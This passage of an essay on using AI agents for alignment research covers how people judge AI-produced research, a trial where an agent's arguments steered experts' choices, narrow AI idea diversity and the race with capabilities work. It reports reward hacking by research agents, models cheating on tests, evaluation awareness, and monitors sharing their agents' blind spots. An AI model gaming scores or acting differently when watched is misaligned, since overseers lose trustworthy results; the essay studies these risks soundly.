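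He expects the remaining, conceptual part to be harder to evaluate, but empirical research could help with it. For example, researchers could find out how training an AI system on one type of question affects its answers to another, and so learn when to trust its reasoning on questions they can't test.

John Wentworth doubts that the two parts separate so cleanly, because ordinary experiments can also contain conceptual errors. When he wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they use to signal to one another, he found some measurements of about one millisecond and others of about ten. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both figures. He thinks the experimenters misunderstood what one kind of experiment measured. It apparently measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between two cells, which can happen well before the cells reabsorb it.

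Carlsmith accepts that someone has to think of this explanation, but it isn't conceptual research in his narrow sense because other people can then test it. Even relativity doesn't count, since physicists could test its predictions.

Wentworth replies that a person can usually confirm a gap that an AI system points out in an argument, but can't confirm the system's report that nothing is missing. The second case seems to me more important for safety assessments, because an assessment is largely a claim that researchers have not overlooked anything serious.

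There is some evidence that published research contains hidden assumptions of this kind. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a reanalysis of ten published papers under alternative choices of method. The papers included little or no discussion of many of the choices that most affected the results, such as a rule for cleaning the data or the choice of a comparison group. In five of the papers, the data also did not support an explicit claim about a particular choice. Readers who concentrated on the choices the papers defended would often have missed others that mattered more.

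AI labour makes it much easier to rerun an analysis in many ways. If a single team had done this with the red-card data, it would have found some of the disagreement that appeared among the 29 teams. Rerunning the analysis would not have caught the error in Wentworth's example, however, because every version would have used the same misunderstood measurement.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Jan Leike's case for automating alignment research relies on the idea that people can recognise good research more easily than they can produce it. This is clearly true of well-defined tasks, such as finding a proof that a computer can check.

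Human graders could partly check the two papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues. They saw what was wrong with the papers but found them hard to read, even though they knew the questions well. One grader, David Africa, called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point that he could not tell what the agent had done. Reviewers who were new to the questions would presumably have needed longer or missed more.

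Safety researchers find it harder to agree on which projects are worth starting. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for empirical safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

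Some of this disagreement was about whether a technique would work, and some arose because one person had misread the proposal. The disagreement may also matter less than it seems. One model wrote all the proposals, so the two in many pairs may have been about equally good, and choosing the slightly worse of two similar projects does little harm. Estimated agreement rose to 77 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with a large difference in score, from researchers who had discussed them and felt confident.

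Experts in other fields don't agree closely either. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals from nine AI systems. The correlation between their scores was 0.56, so one expert's scores accounted for only about 31 per cent of the variation in the other's.

Leike could accept all this, because judging research can be difficult and still be easier than doing it. Even a mediocre judge can improve a set of proposals by discarding the worst-looking ones. This becomes a problem when the set is very large and some bad proposals look as good as the best ones. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is good, and one in 100 is bad but indistinguishable from a good one. A million proposals would then include about 1,000 good ones and 10,000 convincing bad ones. A judge choosing among these would pick a good one only one time in 11, and the odds would be the same with ten million proposals.

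Choosing the best available project is also less demanding than certifying a model. Researchers who choose the second-best project lose some time, but if they approve the least dangerous of several models, it may still be too dangerous to release.

### Experts who work with an agent

So far the judges have worked without help from the agents they were judging. In practice, researchers will often ask an agent to explain the options and recommend one. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who delegate work in this way still make the decisions that matter.

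Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data. Each analyst used Claude Code to study a fictional programme that advised farms, and recommended whether to expand or end it. The analysts had to choose how to measure productivity, how to make the comparison, which farms the estimate should cover and how to weight them.

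Each choice had two defensible options, and a coin toss determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know about the coin toss. The agent made the best honest case for its option, but had instructions to abandon it if the evidence supported the other option.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if it had had no influence. The rate was similar for all four choices, ranging from 81 per cent for the choice of farms to 92 per cent for the measure of productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report on the trial. Among analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's case, 60 per cent switched when it argued for the other option, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed with them.

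The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative, a difference that could be due to chance. But by then the earlier choices had shaped the analysts' estimates. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations from only the options the agent had favoured in those four choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

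Few analysts acknowledged this influence afterwards. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A manager who asked them to explain their work would have heard sensible reasons but had little idea that they came from the agent.

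The trial doesn't show that the agents led anyone into error, because both options were always defensible. The agents also argued for their options more strongly than they might in everyday use, and the work was not alignment research. Analysts may make fewer mistakes with an agent. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report on the trial, six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without an agent made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used one. But those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison is not a fair test of the agent.

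The result matters most for the independence of human judgement. Suppose ten teams face the same choice and use a model with the same preference. If they behaved like these analysts, eight or nine would choose the same option, whereas without the model's influence they might have split evenly. Anyone comparing the ten reports would see a near-consensus and could easily mistake it for ten independent judgements.

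### Training agents on easier tasks

If people cannot reliably judge work on the hardest tasks, developers could train agents on related tasks that people can judge, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests. That might teach it enough about models to design a new test that reveals whether a model is honest.

Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties. The existing tests may not measure honesty very well, in which case the agent would learn to predict the results of flawed tests. And to find out whether the skill had carried over, somebody would have to judge the new test, which people couldn't do reliably in the first place. They also give little weight to the fact that models have learned to write well without a clear measure of good writing, because people can judge writing, so developers could train for it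 directly.

*TASTE* suggests that skill on tasks with clear answers has so far carried over poorly to judging safety research. Claude Fable 5 was the best of the models tested, but its preferences matched the researchers' only 60 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were barely better than chance, although they were among the leaders on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs of proposals, each of these figures could be off by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on pairs that answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think later models could close the gap.

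The AI judges in *IdeaScientist* did better. The best three agreed with the average of the two experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The proposals they judged came from nine systems, so differences in quality may have been easier to see. In either study, a model that matched the experts perfectly would also share any mistakes they made.

Published research could provide training tasks with known answers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes agents that try to reproduce a finding without seeing the original graph. The researchers pay people with doctoral training £150 to rank three or six attempts, to check whether an automated judge captures what experts value. At that price, testing the judge is affordable, but having experts check everything the agents produce would be expensive. An agent could become very good at reproducing published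 results without learning to notice when an experiment had measured the wrong thing, as in Wentworth's example.

Developers would have less need to check each case if they understood in general how training on one task affects performance on another. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a possible solution, and such research could itself make use of a lot of empirical labour. For now, even simpler transfers can fail. For example, one of the agents' weak-to-strong methods made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

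### Helping people to judge

The alternative is to improve human judgement. *TASTE* had modest success with this, raising agreement between researchers from 53 to 68 per cent through discussion and by keeping only the judgements they felt confident about. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had held a separate discussion, so the gain didn't come merely from two people persuading each other. However, the method sets aside the cases on which researchers remained unsure, and those may matter most.

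More ambitious methods, called scalable oversight, use AI systems to help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone. In debate, two systems argue about a claim and narrow their disagreement to one point that a person can decide. Debate seems a natural response to the trial with the analysts, who heard a persuasive case for only one option. Researchers could repeat the trial with a second agent arguing for the other option, to see whether the analysts' choices became more independent.

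Bowkis and colleagues doubt that present versions of these methods are good enough for a safety assessment. When a method breaks a difficult judgement into smaller ones, experts may still disagree about some of the smaller ones. That is tolerable if each is easier than the original, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research. Combining the smaller judgements is a larger problem. In the example of the ten papers, a person could judge each one correctly and still underestimate the risk a hundredfold by treating them as independent. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network that shows how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which would correct the calculation if somebody had identified the shared assumption.

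AI judges could take over some of the reading, but other people's opinions influence them too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an agent has completed its task. After each verdict, the researchers repeated the test with a remark suggesting the opposite. On four sets of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned 141 of 352 correct verdicts. It corrected a larger share of its wrong ones, 83 of 127, so it wasn't following the remarks blindly. But an agent that described its own work confidently might well sway such a judge.

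Different judges can also apply the same standard differently. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), two AI judges graded the same 30 papers written by agents. On one criterion, one judge passed 12 papers and the other passed six. Each judge was very consistent when it regraded a paper, so repeated grading would have made either judge look reliable without showing which was right.

Developers need to know how well reviewers perform, whatever help those reviewers receive. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that a list of approvals is not evidence of this, because careful and automatic approval leave the same record. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Developers could use the share of errors found to measure their review process,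 and check whether that share fell as the number of papers grew.

Such a test covers only errors that somebody knew how to plant. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying judgements that are difficult for everyone involved by using research completed after a model's training data ended. The organisers know the answer, but it isn't in the model's training data, and non-experts can try to reach it with different kinds of AI help. Researchers could also give non-experts tasks that are hard for them but easy for experts, and see which methods bring their answers closest to the experts' answers.

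Another proposal would reduce the volume of research by having an agent replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies containing as much of the same information as possible. The agent's score would depend on how well a second agent, given only the new studies, could predict the conclusions of the originals. People would have much less to read and fewer links between studies to work out. But if all the original papers had relied on the same false assumption, the new studies could reproduce their conclusions perfectly and still be wrong. Somebody would still have to look for that assumption, which would be a good use of the time saved on reading.

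## How AI labour differs from added human researchers

The historical surges added people, who needed training, jobs and reasons to change fields. AI agents need hardly any of this, so several of the old obstacles shrink or disappear. But copies of one model are far more alike than colleagues are, and their mix of strong and weak skills would be odd in a person.

### Supply without careers

After Congress doubled the NIH budget, laboratories trained young scientists who then struggled to get grants. A company that wants more AI researchers can instead start more copies of a trained model and stop them when it no longer needs them. Moving an AI agent to a new topic also takes only new instructions and something to read, whereas Myers found that getting medical researchers to change direction even slightly took a great deal of money.

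Reading about existing methods does seem to help AI agents. Chen and colleagues had agents search for ways to reduce sycophancy, then repeated the search without the guide to existing methods that other agents normally wrote first. The agents closed 21 per cent of the gap to a perfect score without the guide, compared with 29 per cent with it. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so chance could explain much of this. But even if the guide is essential, agents write it once and every later copy can read it, whereas each new human researcher has to learn the field separately.

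AI agents compete for chips rather than for university posts, as the Soviet mathematicians did, and a thousand agents training models at once might need a thousand chips. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their own experiment took 800 agent-hours, which would be 48 minutes each if divided among 1,000 agents. But a single training run could take nearly two hours, and agents learned from one another's earlier results. If the best method depended on ten such runs in sequence, finding it would take most of a day however many agents took part.

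A surge of AI labour can therefore begin much faster than any of the surges of human researchers, and it leaves no researchers looking for jobs when it ends. That makes it more useful than the NIH case would suggest. The drawback is that a company can move its agents away from alignment overnight, without objections from scientists who have careers in the subject.

### How alike the copies are

A second copy of a model has the same knowledge as the first, unlike the émigré mathematicians, who were valuable because they knew things that Americans did not.

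Early research on language models as a source of research ideas mostly judged the ideas one at a time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) reports that one such study, by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), found that the models' ideas often seemed highly novel, though less feasible than people's. Chen, Zhao and Cohan compared whole collections of ideas, because ideas that each seem novel can still be much alike.

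One study compared research ideas from nine AI models with those in 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, the models read the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, then proposed a new research idea. Another model classified every human and AI idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of contribution it proposed. About 12 per cent of the human papers aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47 to 64 per cent of the models' ideas. Only 5 per cent of the papers offered a synthesis of existing methods as their main contribution, compared with 23 to 39 per cent of the models' ideas. People more often explained something, measured it or found out where it failed.

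All nine models, from five developers, leaned the same way. The size of the difference is less certain, because the models were instructed to look for gaps across the papers they received, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The comparison also set the models' first attempts against human ideas that had survived months of work and peer review. Some of the models' ideas were still good individually. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 out of 3 for how precisely its ideas identified the obstacle they would overcome, compared with 2.56 for the published papers.

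*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) offers a two-part explanation of idea diversity. First, each person knows a small and peculiar part of human knowledge, so different people start looking in different places, whereas a model's training blends everyone's knowledge, so its copies all start in the same place. Second, both people and models are subject to fixation, the tendency of early ideas to shape later ones.

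Deng and colleagues asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and asked GPT-4o for ten in each of 99 separate sessions. They sorted every idea by the area of fitness, the need it served and the form of the product. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these features and GPT-4o's covered 89. Within a session, though, people and GPT-4o explored new categories at almost the same rate, so the difference came from where they started.

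The first ideas of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were even more alike. In groups of ten, people's first ideas fell into about 14 of the 28 categories, GPT-4o's into nine and GPT-5.6 Sol's into four. The minimum is three, since every idea belongs to one category of each of the three types, so ten copies of GPT-5.6 Sol began with almost the same idea. Deng and colleagues suspect that training models to be reliable and to follow instructions narrows their first ideas further. If so, more capable models won't necessarily produce more varied ideas.

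### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Fitness products are very different from alignment research, but there is also evidence of narrowing in science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

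Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with a language model that places papers on similar subjects close together in an abstract space. Batches of AI-assisted papers covered 4.6 per cent less of this space than other batches. Papers that built on the same AI-assisted paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another. The researchers describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many scientists work on the same popular topic without engaging with each other's work.

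The papers go back to 1980, so most of the AI was older machine learning, such as neural networks that classify images. The study also can't establish that AI caused the narrowing. The 4.6 per cent narrowing is small, especially as the comparison is between batches of papers. If AI users publish three times as much, they might together still cover more ground than they would have without AI.

It is more worrying for alignment that AI users gathered on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's fame and funding made almost no difference. The equivalent in alignment would be topics with good benchmarks. Agents could crowd into these and leave the rest as neglected as before, a pattern Wentworth already sees among human researchers.

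### Restoring variety

Organisers can do a good deal about this. Deng and colleagues gave each session of GPT-4o a persona chosen at random from a large public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The sessions then covered 208 combinations, the same number as people did. Personas based on famous fitness entrepreneurs helped less, perhaps because the model associates such people with each other. Random personas worsened fixation, so Deng and colleagues also told the model to write ten short titles, make them bolder and more distinct, and only then develop them. With both measures, 83 AI participants produced 240 combinations, compared with 196 from 83 people. Similar instructions did not help people.

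Using several models is another way to get varied ideas. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) collected ideas for products that college students might buy. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models was about as varied as a set of students' ideas, but only slightly more varied than the ideas of the best single model. Ideas were much less varied when many independent sessions were each asked for one, which is the most obvious way to use a surge in AI labour. A session that can see its earlier ideas can at least avoid repeating them.

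Chen and colleagues used a judge to reject unsurprising methods that AI agents proposed in alignment research. For sycophancy, the winning method scored 39 for novelty without the judge and 64 with it. For power seeking, the two scores were 42 and 66. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, so the agents' winning methods were about as novel as people's even without the judge.

How much the missing variety matters is less clear. Students' product ideas that were very different from all of the AI's suggestions tended to appeal less to customers, and the students and the AI produced equal numbers of ideas that were both novel and appealing. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, teams that explored a wider range of methods did not score better. But both results concern problems on which ordinary ideas do well, whereas the synthesis of penicillin needed an unusual idea that a thousand chemists did not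 have.

If a model rarely produces the necessary kind of idea, generating more proposals can compensate up to a point. Suppose that such ideas make up 10 per cent of people's proposals but only 1 per cent of a model's. A 95 per cent chance of getting at least one would take about 30 human proposals or 300 from the model. The extra proposals would cost very little, but someone would have to recognise the right one among 300. If the model never produces that kind of idea, more copies won't help. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the set covered more and more of what the students had thought of, but a few areas remained hard for the models to reach.

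Adding copies of one model is less useful than adding the same number of new researchers with different training. Most of this loss looks avoidable when the task is to produce many ideas. But nobody has shown that giving a model a persona can produce a new way of thinking about alignment, rather than a different starting point within what the model already knows.

### Skills that come separately

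A human researcher brings some ability to run experiments and some judgement about which ones to run. The balance varies, but years of research usually develop both. AI agents have so far been much better at running experiments than at deciding which ones would answer an open question.

Fourie has a model of research teams that shows why this matters. A leader supplies judgement, C, and everyone else supplies execution, X, which means the work of carrying projects out:

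output = C^(1 − β) × X^β

The exponent β, which Fourie sets at 0.6 in the main case, measures how much output depends on execution. If a surge multiplied both judgement and execution by 100, output would also rise 100-fold, leaving aside any parallelisation penalty. If it multiplied only execution, output would rise about 16-fold. Fourie has no direct measurement of β and allows values from 0.4 to 0.8. Over that range, multiplying execution alone would raise output between 6-fold and 40-fold, all below the 100-fold gain from multiplying both.

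The same formula implies that human judgement becomes more valuable as execution increases. Doubling judgement raises output by about a third at any level of execution, so the absolute gain is much larger when output is already high. Wen and colleagues hope that handing well-specified problems to agents will free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. Cotton-Barratt thinks that specifying better things to measure becomes more valuable if empirical labour becomes abundant before conceptual labour does. He also thinks that agents able to do conceptual work well would nearly complete the task, because they could work out how to automate the rest.

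AI labour will probably change how research is organised, as well as its speed. *Building AI Research Fleets*, an essay on automating AI safety work, compares the change to the move from craftsmen to assembly lines. It describes agents that would each specialise in one stage of research, such as reviewing literature or analysing results, while people manage them and answer their requests for guidance. Chen and colleagues have already used a simple version, with separate agents for reading, research and monitoring. But some commenters on the essay doubted that specialised fleets would be the main way to use AI, and Wen's agents did worse when people prescribed their workflow.

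AI models' mix of skills can also change quickly. Another commenter on the essay, a researcher who agreed with its vision, described showing a technical paper to Claude Sonnet 3.5 in November 2024. The model explained the broad vision behind the work, which the paper never mentioned and the researcher's graduate students had apparently not seen as clearly. The commenter concluded that models already had the feel for ideas that research requires but lacked the technical ability to carry them out. Within two years, the usual complaint was that models had the technical ability but lacked the feel for ideas.

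### Where people would learn to judge

Junior researchers do much of the work that agents now do well, and they probably learn judgement from doing it. Someone who has spent a month on an exciting result that turned out to be a coding error will look for such errors next time. Fourie warns that if people learn this way, automating execution could reduce the supply of judgement that his model depends on. I know of no study that has measured this effect among alignment researchers.

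Evidence on how AI affects junior posts is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that teams on AI-assisted papers had 31 per cent fewer junior scientists than other teams, and 11 per cent fewer established ones. Juniors who used AI led their first project after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't, though ambition may explain some of the difference. Fourie cites another study from 2026 in which AI was associated with larger teams.

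His own model predicts both patterns at different times. At first, cheaper execution leads a laboratory to take on more projects and hire people for the tasks that AI can't do. The number of people starts to fall only after AI can do most of the work. If AI costs a tenth as much as a person and β is 0.6, this happens when AI does about 93 per cent of the tasks. A laboratory could therefore go on hiring for years and then stop suddenly.

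In a small field such as alignment, a company that gave all its experiments to agents would save money immediately, but several years later it might have few people who could tell whether the agents' work was sound. If Soares is right that some problems have to wait for a new generation of researchers, the company might also lack the people most likely to rethink the field.

AI agents could give beginners more practice. A student who used to finish two studies a year might direct ten, predicting each result and then finding out where the prediction was wrong. That would develop judgement faster than writing code for somebody else's project, as long as the student checked the agents' results.

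### Memory and shared records

Human researchers remember why they gave up an approach and which measurements they didn't fully trust. They leave much of this unwritten. Chen and colleagues' agents started each attempt afresh, so they lost anything that wasn't in their own notes or the shared records.

Agents can share these records faster than people can pass on what they know. Whenever an agent finished an attempt, it posted the result and a copy of its code to a forum, and the others could build on both straight away. American mathematicians, by contrast, took years to absorb what their Soviet colleagues knew. The agents closed 23 per cent of the gap on sycophancy with the forum and 17 per cent in a single run without it. However, the same full arrangement scored 29 per cent in the comparison about the literature guide, so its own scores differed by as much as the forum's apparent benefit.

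Good records also have a drawback, because agents that extend existing code have less reason to start again. The methods grew more complicated over time for all ten alignment failures. Later methods scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score was weaker and sometimes reversed. A fresh session might help an agent escape the fixation that Deng and colleagues describe, but not if the agent begins by reading all the other agents' latest work. Organisers could keep some agents away from the forum for the first day, then compare their findings with those of the other agents.

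Shared records probably make a surge in AI labour more useful than the human cases suggest, at least for work that people can write down. *Building AI Research Fleets* advises research groups to prepare by keeping full, current documentation in one place where AI systems can load it. The advantage is smaller for conceptual work, where a vague sense that something is wrong may matter more than any recorded result.

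### Researchers that resemble their subject

Unlike a chemist studying molecules, an AI agent studying alignment is the same kind of thing as the system it studies, and sometimes the same model. This was not true of the researchers in any of the historical cases.

Unlike human researchers, AI agents can also be the systems that alignment research studies, which could help in several ways. Researchers can run an experiment on thousands of identical copies of the agent that designed it, examine their internals, and change one thing at a time. Models can also supply their own training material. In Chen and colleagues' study, 74 per cent of the methods used text written by the target model, so the agents reduced misbehaviour without a better model to imitate. Cotton-Barratt imagines a further step, in which a model that cares about being aligned helps to decide how training should change it.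 He compares this to meditation rather than surgery on one's own brain. He also points out that it is hard to be confident that a model's intentions are good enough to start the process.

An AI researcher's resemblance to the model it studies could also do harm, because the researcher may share the fault it is looking for. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani which found that training a model to be consistent can entrench existing misalignment. In a milder example, reward hacking was one of the ten failures Chen and colleagues' own agents were trying to fix, yet some agents resubmitted unchanged models in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The agents and the monitor that approved their code both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor could have the same blind spots and miss the behaviour that mattered most.

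The similarity therefore helps when a flawed model is the subject of research on its flaw, but it is a risk when that model is the only investigator. Developers can reduce this risk by having another company's model check the work, but the nine models that produced research ideas came from different companies and all had the same bias.

### Which lessons carry over

Lessons about how long recruiting takes apply least to AI labour. Those about ideas and judgement mostly still apply, some more strongly.

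| Lesson from past surges and crowdsourcing | With AI labour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training newcomers takes years | Weakens | Copies start trained and mainly need recent literature |
| Changing topics is slow and expensive | Weakens | New instructions and reading are usually enough |
| Newcomers displace others when places are fixed | Weakens for posts, holds for chips | Agents need no jobs, but they need computing power |
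| Uncoordinated teams produce results that don't combine | Weakens | One organisation can give every copy the same protocol |
| Newcomers with different training bring missing ideas | Reverses for copies of one model | They start from the same knowledge, though personas and mixed models restore some variety |
| Newcomers pass on skills to the people around them | May reverse | Agents may take the work from which beginners learn |
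| Crowds need results that others can judge cheaply | Holds | Agents produce far more to judge |
| Many matching answers can share one mistake | Holds more strongly | Copies have the same blind spots |
| Someone who knows the field must prepare the problem | Holds | Agents are still weak at deciding what would answer an open question |
| A clear test can't replace a missing idea | Holds | Extra attempts help only if the model can have the idea |
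| Large fields concentrate on familiar work | Holds | Agents favour well-known methods, and AI users gather where data are plentiful |

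## Whether alignment research would keep pace with capabilities research

A company that can start thousands of AI researchers in a day has to choose how to divide them between alignment and capabilities research. Because these researchers can also speed up capabilities work, alignment research could become several times faster and still fall further behind the systems it is supposed to make safe.

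### Two feedback loops

Joe Carlsmith compares two levels that rise over time. The capability frontier is how capable a developer's most powerful AI system is, and the safety range is how capable a system the developer could build and use safely. Development is safe only while the frontier stays within the range.

AI labour can improve both capabilities and safety, and each improvement can lead to another. In the capability loop, better AI does better capabilities research, which produces better AI. In the safety loop, better AI does better alignment research, which lets the developer safely use still better AI for alignment research. Carlsmith's safety loop also includes help with risk evaluation and coordination between developers. Reaching superintelligence safely requires the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to restrain it at every stage.

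The safety loop depends on the capability loop for better agents, but the capability loop can run without the safety loop, at least until misaligned agents start to spoil the research. Capabilities teams can use the better agents as soon as alignment teams can, so better agents alone won't put alignment research ahead. To get ahead, it also needs a larger share of the agents or more benefit from each one.

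Suppose a developer's safety range extends six units beyond its frontier, where a unit is one month's frontier progress before the surge. If the surge raises the frontier by three units a month and the range by two, the lead disappears after six months, even though the range is growing twice as fast as the frontier did before the surge. If the range grew by 2.5 units a month, the lead would last a year. Once the lead was gone, the developer would have to slow the frontier down or build systems it didn't know how to make safe.

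Nobody can measure these distances. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI published a record of its base models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, in December 2026 and suggested that it could help the industry pace the frontier. The record might provide a rough measure of the frontier, but alignment researchers have no such measure of the safety range.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that much safety research consists of finding out when a system is too dangerous to build or release. Such research is much less useful if competition prevents a developer from stopping in response to the results, and more labour for safety tests would not remove that pressure.

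### Why capabilities research may pull ahead

Capabilities researchers have better measures of success than alignment researchers. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The best published score was about 20 per cent when the benchmark appeared in 2024, and several models scored above 85 per cent by early 2026. An automated researcher can work towards such a score for as long as its budget lasts. A score for qualities such as accepting correction or not seeking power is much harder to define.

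Claude Sonnet 3.7 and later models cheated on programming tests, so Lermen's further claim that a model can't fake high performance on a capability test is too strong. The more important difference between the two fields is the harm that can follow from trusting a false score. A capabilities team may only waste a training run, whereas an alignment team may approve a dangerous system.

Alignment scores can also become less trustworthy as models improve, because the models may recognise when they are being tested. Lermen cites a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to distinguish records of evaluations from records of ordinary use. It scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for humans. When Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview during tests, it found signs of evaluation awareness in 29 per cent of transcripts, although the model mentioned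 being in a test in only about 1 per cent. Suppressing the internal signal made the model misbehave modestly more often.

Alignment researchers can still make rapid progress where a good benchmark exists, as Anthropic's agents did on ten kinds of misbehaviour. But Chen and colleagues note that the benchmarks need adjusting for each model, because the tasks are too easy for more capable models. If new models arrive twice as often, people have to make these adjustments twice as often.

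Faster progress also leaves less time to study each generation. Lermen uses a simple model in which AI's ability to do AI research, C, grows in proportion to itself:

dC/dt = kC

C then has a constant doubling time of ln 2 / k months, so doubling k halves the time that AI spends at any given level. Lermen warns that AI could pass very quickly from human level to far beyond it, which would require k to be large or to keep growing. He acknowledges that slow experiments, scarce hardware or a shortage of new ideas could prevent this.

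Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition between developers to shorten this time too. Relative to its earlier level, the amount of alignment research per step in capability is:

alignment speed-up / capabilities speed-up

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. For Anthropic to do as much alignment research for each step in capabilities as it used to, that research would also have to go about 1.9 times as fast. If it went 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic would do about 79 per cent as much per step. Neither Anthropic nor METR has published a figure for how much alignment research has sped up.

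### Why alignment research may keep up

Many alignment experiments need little computing power. According to Africa, Anthropic prefers to run ten experiments on weak models rather than one compute-intensive experiment on a large one. A company could therefore speed up part of its alignment research considerably while using most of its computing power for other work.

Developers also have commercial reasons to make their models reliable. A bank won't give an agent access to its accounts if the agent lies about what it has done. Capabilities teams can't make much use of agents that fake experimental results, so a developer must solve some alignment problems to benefit from a surge. However, this gives companies a strong reason to fix only the failures that users notice. A model that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do serious harm would sell as well as an aligned one.

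The commercial pressure may weaken if companies stop selling their best models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that are best at coding or AI research for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that could speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. If companies kept these models internal, customers would not discover the models' failures, and outside alignment researchers could not study the models or use them as assistants.

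Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss another reason for optimism, though they argue against the policy it supports. Alignment progress may depend on frontier progress, because more capable models are better research assistants and more realistic subjects to study. If so, slowing development would also slow alignment. Whether the benefit of better models outweighs the time lost to faster development depends on how much better the assistants become. If a new generation triples the pace of alignment research but lasts half as long as the previous one, researchers do 1.5 times as much work as they did in the previous generation. If it raises the pace by only half, they do three-quarters as much.

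### How companies divide agents and computing power

Companies largely choose how to divide labour between alignment and capabilities, so their past choices are some of the best evidence about how they would divide it. In the best-known commitment, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to superintelligence alignment, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 report in *Fortune* that it never kept the promise. This suggests that a public commitment is not enough by itself to ensure that alignment research gets the promised resources, though one case doesn't establish how much other companies devote to alignment.

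Competition makes such promises hard to keep. Ten of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed described a trade-off between using chips to serve customers and using them to speed up research. Neither use gives alignment a larger share of the chips. One interviewee thought that $100,000 of computing could replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, which would make research an attractive use of chips. Ten interviewees also mentioned financial pressure to release products, and a startup founder said that companies must keep raising billions from investors who want to see revenue grow.

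Outsiders have proposed minimum shares for safety research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an example in which companies would have to use 25 per cent of their computing power for published safety research and 70 per cent for customers, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities research.

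A regulator would find such rules hard to enforce. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is much harder to tell which training is for safety. Some safety research also makes models more useful, so a company could meet its quota partly by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

### Two models of the trade-off

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studied these choices in two papers from November 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can limit both the danger from AI and the delay to its development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research.

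Both papers use the same scenario, based on judgements by the AI Futures Project. It starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. Capabilities research gets 50 per cent of the computing power, customers get 45 per cent and safety research gets 5 per cent. The total doubles every six months. Capability, F, rises at the rate:

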